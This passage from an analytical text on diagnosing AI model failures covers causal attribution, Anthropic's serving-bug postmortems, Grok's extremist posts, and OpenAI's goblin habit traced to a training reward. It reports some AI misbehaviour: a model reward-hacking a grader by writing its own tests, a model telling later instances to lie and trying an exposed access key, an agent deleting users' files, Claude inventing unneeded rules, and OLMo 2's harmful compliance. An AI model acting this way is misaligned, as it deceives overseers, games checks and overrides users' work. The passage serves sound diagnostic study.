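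Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, explain a single strange value. They assume that someone has drawn a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. A conditional outlier score then measures how surprising a value is, given the values of its direct causes. For example, a heart rate of 130 is unusual in a resting patient, but much less so if the patient has a temperature of 40 °C. The heart rate's conditional score is low and the temperature's is high, so the method attributes most of the anomaly to the temperature.

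Each variable is a function of its causes and its own random noise. The method treats the noise terms as the participants. It replaces some of them with ordinary values, measures how far the final outlier score falls, and repeats this for every combination.

The method requires knowing how each noise term is distributed under normal conditions, which *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes with the Heteroscedastic Noise Model* (2022) calls hard to determine in medicine. The same paper objects that the shares explain how extreme a value is, not how likely the patient is to become ill. MAD-Bench showed how wide this gap between anomaly and severity can be. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) adds that the version Budhathoki and colleagues published in 2022 assumes the fault is in a variable's noise, never in the link between two variables. The 2023 paper extends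 the method to faulty links. The number of combinations needed to compute Shapley values also doubles with each extra variable, so *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) uses gradients, or rates of change, instead.

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to a drop in a model's performance. Their participants are the mechanisms in the causal graph, such as the distribution of ages or the chance of sepsis at a given age. For each combination of mechanisms, they estimate how the model would perform if only those had changed. They measure the effect on performance instead of the size of the shift because a small shift can severely degrade performance while a large one does no harm.

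Suppose the sepsis model's error rate rises from 10% to 22% after the hospital admits more old patients and the new strain arrives:

| What has changed | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Only the ages | 14% |
| Only the strain | 15% |
| Both | 22% |

The ages add 4 points if they change first and 22 − 15 = 7 if they change second, so their share is the average, 5.5 points. The strain adds 5 points if it changes first and 22 − 14 = 8 if it changes second, so its share is 6.5. The shares add up to the full 12 points. A mechanism that changed without affecting the errors would get a share of zero, and one that made the model better would get a negative share.

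The gain from repairing a problem differs from its share. Fixing the age problem alone would lower the error rate from 22% to 15%, a gain of 7 points, and fixing the strain problem alone would gain 8. The two gains add up to 15 points, more than the whole rise, because the changes make each other worse. The gains are a better guide than the shares for deciding what to repair first, and they match the counterfactual test for an origin.

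The hospital never observes a month in which only the patients' ages changed. Zhang and colleagues estimate what that month would look like by reweighting old cases, much as WATCH does. Both methods therefore need old data with at least some cases like every new one. If new patients are older than anyone in the records, Zhang and colleagues' method can't work out how much each change contributed to the problem.

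They tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on four hospitals in the American Midwest and applied it to 250 patients from four in the South. To create a known cause of error, they first removed many older patients from the Midwestern data. The model's Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, was 0.0366 worse in the South. The method assigned 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age.

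They then collected more older patients from the Midwest and retrained the model. Its performance in the South improved by 10.8%, and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This also worked better than retraining on both regions together or on the 250 Southern patients alone. The improvement is strong evidence that age mattered, and few attribution methods are tested this way. It doesn't confirm the 29.5% figure, however, because a gain from retraining and a Shapley share measure different things.

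In a second case, on tissue images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the loss in accuracy to differences in how the images looked, and little to differences in how their appearance related to tumours. That agrees with earlier work in which adapting models to each hospital's images had helped. But nobody knows how much of the loss each factor actually caused.

### The graph has to be right

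Zhang and colleagues show why the causal graph can't be left out. Take a model that predicts Y as φ times X. In one world, Y causes X and the average of Y moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In another, X causes Y and the average of X moves by the same amount. The rise in squared error is

(1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²)

in both. The blame should go entirely to Y in the first world and entirely to X in the second, yet the model's performance is identical. In general, nobody can work out the direction of the arrow from such data alone, so a person who knows the subject has to supply it.

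Some causal arrows are easy to draw for sepsis, such as the one from age to sepsis risk, since sepsis can't affect age. But sepsis raises the level of lactate in the blood, and the model uses lactate to predict sepsis, so this causal arrow runs from outcome to input. An engineer who drew every arrow from input to outcome would get it wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a reversed arrow spread the blame over both variables. The shares still added up to the right total, so the engineer couldn't detect the mistake from the output.

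Software can propose a causal graph when nobody has drawn one, as in *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024). But simulations in that paper suggest that even with the correct graph, Shapley shares may miss a cause when the disturbance is smaller than the ordinary noise in the data.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the data include every relevant variable. The new strain already poses a problem for this assumption because the hospital has no column for it, so the method can only show that the risk at a given age has changed. A software fault would be harder to find. If an update started to deliver lactate readings in the wrong units, the method would identify the distribution of lactate as the cause, and an engineer could spend weeks looking for an explanation in the patients.

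## Faults outside the model: Claude's serving errors and Grok's instructions

In August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, got worse answers because of faults in the serving software, a real version of the lactate problem. The models themselves had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three of these faults, all active at once in late August.

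| Fault | Models and dates | Share of requests | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | No figure | Rollback |
| Compiler error in choosing tokens | Haiku 3.5, late August to 4 September; probably Opus 3, until 12 September; possibly Sonnet 4 | No figure | Rollback, then an exact calculation |

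### Requests sent to the wrong servers

From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to separate servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a context window of a million tokens. A context window is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) a model can take in at once. The misrouted requests got worse answers, though Anthropic doesn't explain why this happened to short requests.

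On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers so that none is overloaded. The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, up from around 0.8% originally. An engineer who checked only the latest changes would have found this one, but undoing it would probably have returned the share to its original level and left the original error in place.

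The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a server had answered a user, it was likely to get that user's next messages too. Suppose 1,000 people send 20 messages each and 0.8% of the messages, or 160, go to the wrong server. If each message were routed independently, about 148 people would get at least one bad answer, and most of them would get only one. If everyone stayed on their first server, eight people would get 20 bad answers each. The share of bad requests is the same in both cases, but in the second a few people find Claude useless while everyone else sees no problem.

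About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through cloud companies. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

### Two errors in choosing words

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software then draws one at random. The other two faults were in the second step.

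On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured the servers that run Claude on TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. Some people who wrote in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

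Anthropic may have had the remedy earlier. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a notice in which Anthropic reported that a rollout of its serving software had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, until the company rolled it back on 28 August. The dates match those of the corrupted output. If this was the same fault, Sonnet 4 users waited another five days for a fix that Opus users already had.

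The third fault was a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a chip can run. To avoid nonsense, Claude's serving software draws only from the most likely tokens, typically those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. It found them with a fast method called approximate top-k, which can make mistakes about the least likely candidates, but those hardly matter. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), the bug made this method return completely wrong results and sometimes drop the most likely token.

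For example, after "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 90%, "a" 4%, "located" 3% and "Lyon" 3%. If the software loses "Paris", it has to choose among the other three, whose chances rise to 40%, 30% and 30%.

The bug had been there for some time, and an earlier repair had hidden it:

1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the likeliest token when the randomness setting was at zero. They added a workaround.
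2. In August 2025, they found what they took to be the cause. Parts of the calculation used numbers of different precision, so they could disagree about which token was likeliest.
3. Later that month, they released a rewrite that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary.
4. The workaround had also been masking the bug in approximate top-k, which now began to affect users.

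Anthropic rolled the rewrite back and then switched to an exact top-k calculation, which had become fast enough to use.

### Why tracing took a month

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. At first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Willison points out that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded, so this is another base-rate problem.

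When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports looked like random deterioration. An investigator who assumed a single cause would have found evidence against every candidate. The routing error couldn't explain the Thai characters, for instance, and the output corruption began too late to account for complaints from before 25 August.

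Anthropic's own tests also failed to detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic admits it relied too much on noisy evaluations. If a model normally gets 80% of 500 test questions right, its score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Sending 0.8% of the questions to the wrong server would lower the score by only 0.64 points, even if the model failed every one of them. A test run on separate servers would not have been affected by the routing error at all, which is why Anthropic promised to run its evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

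Anthropic's privacy rules were another obstacle. They restrict when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't look at the bad answers they needed to reproduce. The conversations they could read were probably unrepresentative, since users are more likely to report a Thai word in an English sentence than slightly weaker reasoning.

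The compiler bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on what the chip calculated before or after it and on whether debugging tools were running. Turning on those tools to examine the error could make it disappear.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software developer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. A unit test could check whether top-k returns the largest numbers, which needs no user data and has a definite answer. Such a test seems a better remedy for this fault than more evaluations, although it would have caught the bug only if it included the right batch sizes and configurations.

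### What reproduction and rollback can prove

Anthropic's evidence was strongest for the compiler bug. Its engineers wrote a short program that triggered the error on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors, which isolates the fault from the rest of the system. The evidence of harm varies by model. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and had user complaints consistent with the bug for Opus 3. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 despite an extensive investigation, but rolled the change back as a precaution.

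Rolling back Sonnet 4 was sensible, because it took little effort and the model might have had the bug. But the rollback can't show whether the bug was there, because Anthropic also fixed Sonnet 4's corrupted output on 2 September and began correcting the routing on 4 September. Any improvement users noticed could have come from those repairs.

Anthropic was more confident in its early announcements than the evidence allowed. On 9 September, in its log of public notices, *Model output quality* (2025), it described two resolved faults and said the second had affected some Sonnet 4 requests. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the same "resolved" fault. By 17 September, it said only that Sonnet 4 could have been affected.

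### Grok's instructions

Two months before Anthropic's report, Elon Musk's company xAI also blamed something outside the model. On 8 July 2025 its chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to software upstream of the bot had added outdated instructions to the model's input at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

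xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system to find which instructions mattered, and blamed three of them. The first was to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The second was to reflect the tone, context and language of the post Grok was answering, which in a thread full of hate speech meant writing more of it. The third was to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

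xAI published this explanation within four days, while Anthropic needed more than a month from the first complaints. An instruction is a line of text that an engineer can delete and restore in seconds. Grok's answers were also public and extreme, so nobody needed permission to read them or a sensitive test to detect that something was wrong.

However, xAI did not report how often the extremist answers appeared with and without each line. It also claimed, as quoted by Wccftech, that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Musk seemed to disagree. According to Maginative (2025), he wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, the general model underlying Grok.

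Grok's instructions and the model itself may both have contributed to the posts. Removing the lines from the instructions may have stopped the posts, but another model given the same lines might only have been rude. Giving the instructions to several models and comparing the answers would test this, but xAI didn't report such an experiment.

The explanation that Grok echoed other people's posts is also incomplete, since some of its Nazi references were unprompted, according to Engadget. The historian Angus Johnston calls the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified" in a report reproduced by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

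Outsiders could check only part of this. xAI had published Grok's main instructions, and *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The programmer Lucas Hansen described that change to Fortune (2025) on the day of the posts. But the added line was not one of the three that xAI blamed. xAI removed it from Grok 3's prompt after the incident, as The Decoder reports, while the new Grok 4 had a similar permission. Since xAI removed both this line and the outdated instructions, outsiders can't tell from the repair which mattered more.

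The New York Times compared Grok's answers under successive versions of the prompt. The Decoder reports that by 11 July, updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. This is fair evidence that small changes to the prompt can shift the political slant of Grok's answers, but the Times didn't test whether such changes could make Grok praise Hitler.

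The incident also caused another. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI had by then put its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, so Willison could link to the exact change the company made to the prompt in response.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem again the next year. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, the company traced weeks of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

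- On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The software was meant to do this once, but it repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
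- On 16 April, it added an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. It removed this on 20 April.

The second change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and it took over a week to trace. As with the December workaround, an unrelated change hid the fault. This one altered how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers used. A separate internal experiment made the bug even harder to reproduce.

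Like xAI, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and found that the word limits did harm. Several weeks of testing before release had found no problem. In a broader set of evaluations run later, performance on one evaluation dropped by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. When many lines are tested on many evaluations, one drop of that size could be chance, but seeing it in both models makes that less likely. Anthropic adds that the instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so the same line might be harmless in a different prompt.

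Users could investigate some of this themselves using their own session records. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the actions Claude took through other software. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. This fits Anthropic's explanation, but her records aren't enough to determine how much each change contributed.

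InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that the word limits stayed in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user wrote a script to counteract them and got better results, which InfoQ treats as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. This support is weak because the script targeted five problems at once.

Some users had lost patience by then, and several told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that they felt "gaslit" because the company had seemed to deny that anything was wrong.

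### When no single fault turns up

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent, in October 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found several small faults and some gradual changes in how people used the product, but no single large fault. One bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. Answers also got worse each time the software summarised a long conversation to make room for more.

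The team could get around the privacy problem when users submitted reports, because engineers could then trace the reported conversation through the whole system to the exact hardware that had produced it. With enough reports, engineers can see where to look before anyone reads them. For example, if one group of servers handles 1% of requests but produces 20% of the complaints, its complaint rate is about 25 times that of the other servers.

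The team also removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off, so that fewer things could differ between users. It tested two months of prompt changes and ruled them out. It found two extra line breaks in the model's input and concluded that they made no difference.

Even so, the team missed a fault that had been in public releases since 1 October. An outside developer, John Zachary Fitch, reported it with a reproduction in January 2026. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traces it to a security measure that ran before Codex started. Programs that Codex launched could receive different settings from those in the user's command line and then fall back on slower alternatives without showing an error. This happened only in release builds and on certain computers. A search that finds no large cause can therefore rule out only the causes its investigators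 thought to test.

Some failures, like the shop assistant's £5,000 refund, need both a fault in the model and a gap in the software around it. In July 2026, OpenAI looked into reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. It said this happened most often when users gave Codex full access without a sandbox, which would have confined it to a safe area (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to change the user's home folder setting to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

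### A restriction that looked like a fault

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". In June it released Fable 5 with hidden restrictions that could change its answers to some requests about language-model research. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the aim was to stop competitors from using Claude to build rival models. Anthropic withdrew the restrictions after two days, promised to notify users of any future block, and admitted that hiding them had been wrong.

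To users, a deliberate restriction can look just like a serving error. By November, users were accusing Claude of sabotaging their AI research, and some cited Claude's own statements as proof. El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos* quotes Drew Breunig, a company founder, who objects that asking a model about its behaviour proves nothing, because it will usually apologise after a disappointing session, whatever it did.

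Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage work, though it acknowledged limiting the AI-research abilities of a later version, Fable 5.2. It attributed many of the remaining complaints to excessive caution, in which Claude makes up rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had observed this in Fable 5, in Opus 5.5 and in its internal work. It suggested asking Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones, and said it was working on a fix for future versions.

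## A habit traced to a reward: the goblins in OpenAI's models

From late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly compared things to goblins, gremlins and other creatures, often where the comparison was out of place. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists examples that users reported, such as "ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. A habit learned in training stays in a model's weights, so an engineer can't delete it in seconds like a bad instruction.

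### From a word count to one setting

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

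OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. A large percentage rise can also be hard to notice when a word is rare. If one answer in 10,000 had contained "goblin" before the launch, fewer than three in 10,000 would have afterwards.

After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, staff and users noticed a much bigger increase, and OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality setting. These settings change ChatGPT's style through the system prompt. The "Nerdy" setting produced 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the relative rates:

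Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7

All other traffic: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34

A Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins, on average, as any other response.

This kind of breakdown needs only logged answers and a record of each user's setting. It also counts against the explanation that the models were merely copying a fashion on the internet, because, as OpenAI argues, the word would then have been spread more evenly. But the breakdown doesn't show why Nerdy answers mentioned goblins so often. People who choose that setting may talk more about fantasy games. The Nerdy prompt also included instructions to use language playfully and enjoy the world's strangeness, though the part OpenAI published doesn't mention creatures.

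The change between versions is more informative. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives figures from OpenAI's chart for the change in mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4:

| Personality setting | Change in "goblin" mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell |

If the Nerdy prompt and its users stayed much the same, neither can explain a 40-fold rise. If the 78-fold gap describes GPT-5.4, and the rest of the traffic changed about as much as the Default setting did, the gap under GPT-5.2 was only about threefold. Something in the model had probably changed, and OpenAI suspected the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions.

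### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI used Codex to go through answers that the model wrote during reinforcement learning. It separated those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" from those that didn't, and compared their rewards on the same task:

uplift = average reward with the word − average reward without it.

Matching by task rules out the possibility that some tasks, such as fantasy writing, simply had both more goblins and higher scores.

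The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. Its uplift was positive in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The company did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the uplift, so it is hard to judge how strong this result is. The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2% is 21, with a positive uplift in 16. A fair coin lands heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses about 1.3% of the time. That would be unlikely for a single reward chosen in advance, but if OpenAI had checked 20 rewards unrelated to goblins, at least one would do this well about 23% of the time. Luck is still a poor explanation, because the reward that stood out was for the same personality that stood out in the traffic.

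A bigger weakness is that answers that mention goblins probably differ from the others in more than one word. They may be more playful throughout, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. OpenAI's account is consistent with this, since it begins with a reward for playful style.

OpenAI could test this without retraining by changing "little goblin" to "little problem" in an answer and scoring it again. If the score fell, the reward favoured the word itself. If it stayed the same, the goblins were only a by-product of the style the reward favoured. Filtering creature words out of the training data would then change the model's vocabulary but leave it just as whimsical.

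### How the habit left its setting

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out why goblins also appeared without the prompt, the company tracked goblin mentions during training in samples with and without it. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, the rate might go from 1% to 5% with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.1% without it. Both are fivefold rises, even though nearly all the mentions are still in Nerdy answers.

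OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other behaviour. The curves are good evidence that the habit grew in both conditions during the same training, but something else in that training could have caused both increases. The curves are also hard to reconcile with the traffic figures, where mentions rose 40-fold in Nerdy and by less than two-thirds in Default. Users' questions differ from training tasks, and later training may have changed the rates again. Either could explain the mismatch, but OpenAI doesn't discuss it.

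It also proposes a feedback loop:

1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of these contain goblins.
2. The model therefore writes goblins more often during training.
3. OpenAI reuses some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The model imitates those examples and becomes even more likely to write goblins.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin", so the data included material for the third step. The search also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI did not report how many of the examples came from earlier models or how much GPT-5.5 learned from them. A method for ranking training examples by influence might help estimate how much it learned.

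In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the goblin case in a controlled experiment with small open models. They fine-tuned the models on answers that mentioned goblins, with the same system prompt before every example, and then counted how often they mentioned goblins under that prompt and under others. In some runs, they first taught the model the habit with no system prompt. The results below are averages over three specific prompts.

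| Goblin training | Answers with goblins under the specific prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under the specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under the specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A habit that the model learned only under a specific prompt hardly spread beyond that prompt. This was also true of a prompt that closely followed the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, where the gap between the two rates was about 62 percentage points. But if the model had already learned the habit with no prompt, later training under a specific prompt made the habit more common nearly everywhere.

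Zhao and colleagues explain this with a "default persona", the character a model adopts when it has no special instructions, which they think also influences its behaviour under other prompts. On this account, a habit should spread widely if training changes the default persona and stay local if it is trained under a very different prompt. Across the 15 training prompts they tried, habits stayed more local the further the prompt moved the model's state from its default, with correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

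These results suggest that the third step of OpenAI's loop mattered more than direct transfer from the Nerdy reward. Once goblins appear in general fine-tuning examples, the model learns to mention them by default. However, the goblin experiment used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, on models far smaller than OpenAI's, so it can't refute the evidence from the training curves.

### The rise in GPT-5.5

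OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop confirms that much of the goblin talk came from that setting. But retiring the personality removed the prompt and didn't change the trained model, so the drop is no evidence about the reward's role.

The Nerdy setting was never available to users in GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* shows that when OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin.

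OpenAI says GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The company has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but presumably too late for this model. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether GPT-5.5 trained on the old reward or picked up the habit from earlier models' answers in its fine-tuning data.

Retraining could show whether the reward caused the habit directly or the habit spread through the creature examples in the training data. OpenAI would need to train four versions from the same starting point: one with the reward and the examples, one with only the reward, one with only the examples, and one with neither. It would repeat each run a few times and count goblins in ordinary answers. If goblins rose only in the versions with the reward, the reward was acting directly, whereas a rise only in the versions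 with the examples would mean the habit was spreading through the data.

OpenAI has reported no such experiment, or even a single run with only the reward removed. Because it made both repairs together, a later model without the goblin habit would support the explanation as a whole but wouldn't show which repair worked. Outsiders may not even be able to check whether a later model still has the habit. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest models.

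For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The line appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. PC Gamer calls this a "band aid solution", which is fair for GPT-5.5, since the instruction suppresses the habit without removing it. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so users can test its effect.

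### What outsiders found

The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, published just before OpenAI's explanation, quotes Arena, a site where people compare models. Arena had also measured a rise in "goblin" and similar words across GPT models. It gave the models no instruction to avoid creatures, so its data are independent evidence that the habit extended beyond OpenAI's own products.

The post's own tests found almost no sign of the goblin habit. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins when asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The post cited these results as evidence against an origin in training on human feedback, and tentatively favoured the explanation that coding personas sometimes triggered the mentions of goblins.

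Ten answers are too few to support that conclusion. If a habit appears in 1% of answers, a sample of ten has about a 10% chance of containing it. The questions were also poorly suited to detecting the habit. The models used goblins as metaphors for other things, such as ovens and software bugs, and a model can do that constantly and still name a giraffe when asked for an animal.

A later note under the post concedes that the blogger Scott Alexander correctly guessed that a few human raters liked goblin imagery and that training exaggerated their feedback. OpenAI gives a similar account, but blames a reward signal and doesn't mention raters who liked goblins.

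### Is a harmless habit worth tracing?

OpenAI describes a single "little goblin" as harmless or even charming. A queue sorted by expected loss would put it near the bottom, which would be correct if the only harm considered were that done by the word itself.

A trivial anomaly like this is still worth tracing because it can have a serious cause. Here, a reward that OpenAI meant for one setting seems to have changed the model's behaviour in others, and a habit that does real damage could spread the same way. The goblins made the spread easier to trace because they could be counted by searching for one word, which was not possible with the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

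Zhao and colleagues produced a more serious case with reinforcement learning. They trained a small model to solve programming problems under a prompt that described it as an expert programmer. The grader had a loophole that let the model pass by writing its own test function, even an empty one. The model never used this loophole before training, but afterward it cheated in 49.8% of answers under the programmer prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to exploit the reward.

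They then added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour outside the training prompt:

total loss = loss on the task + w × (distance between the new and original models' answers with no system prompt).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and w was 0.05. Cheating fell to 0.2% or less under all four prompts tested, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. A developer could try the same penalty when training a personality, although nobody has shown that it works on a model the size of GPT-5.5.

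Few anomalies can be traced this way. It helped that OpenAI was looking for a rare word with a clear spelling, that two-thirds of the word's uses came from one small setting, and that one reward stood out. Even with access to the traffic, the rewards and the training data, OpenAI needed more than five months to get from the first measurement to a published explanation. Bogdanovici points out in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that the same training could have spread habits with no telltale word, such as a preference for certain kinds of argument or a lower tolerance for negativity.

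Wu and colleagues warn that frequency alone doesn't make a phrase a tic, because technical terms need repeating and reassurance is sometimes appropriate. Comparing two versions of a model also involves so many words that chance alone would produce a long list of false alarms.

More serious anomalies need the same investigators. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes six kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, a model left instructions telling later instances of itself to lie, and in another, a model tried to use an exposed access key. OpenAI now publishes such reports whether or not it has "fully explained or mitigated" the behaviour, which suggests that it doesn't expect to trace everything quickly.

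A sensible compromise would be to break down every anomaly by traffic segment, which takes little effort, and to examine rewards and training data only when one segment stands out. That rule would have worked for GPT-5.4 but might have failed one version earlier, because Nerdy produced only about 8% of GPT-5.2's goblins, on the rough estimate above.

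## Tracing a behaviour to training examples: harmful compliance in OLMo 2

OpenAI traced its goblins by searching for a word, but most harmful behaviour has no identifying word. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced one such behaviour, harmful compliance, in OLMo 2, a family of language models from the research institute AllenAI. AllenAI publishes its training data and the intermediate versions of its models, so outsiders can change the data and retrain the models.

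AllenAI trained OLMo 2 with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 378,341 pairs of answers. For each prompt, it collected answers from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. It labelled the highest-graded answer "accepted" and a randomly chosen answer from the rest "rejected".

After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter version sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. On 120 prompts of this kind, 7.63% of its answers were harmful. It rarely complied without the formatting instruction, and the SFT version almost always refused either way. In the 32-billion-parameter version, 25% of answers were harmful when the prompt included a formatting instruction. Testing harmful requests on their own would miss this problem, even though users often set word limits.

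These percentages measure the frequency of harmful answers, not their severity. A language model, GPT-5-mini, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and Xiao and Aranguri counted every answer that scored above 50. A human annotator agreed with 90.6% of GPT-5-mini's labels. Some requests were fairly mild, such as a request for something hurtful to shout at one's parents.

### Finding the behaviour without looking for it

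Xiao and Aranguri compared how the model's answers changed during DPO with what each training pair encouraged. They represented both as vectors, or lists of numbers, calculated from activations. In each case they ran two answers through the SFT model, averaged its activations over each answer, and subtracted:

behaviour-change vector = activations for the DPO model's answer − activations for the SFT model's answer

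datapoint vector = activations for the accepted answer − activations for the rejected answer

They then scored each training pair by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors a and b:

score = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b).

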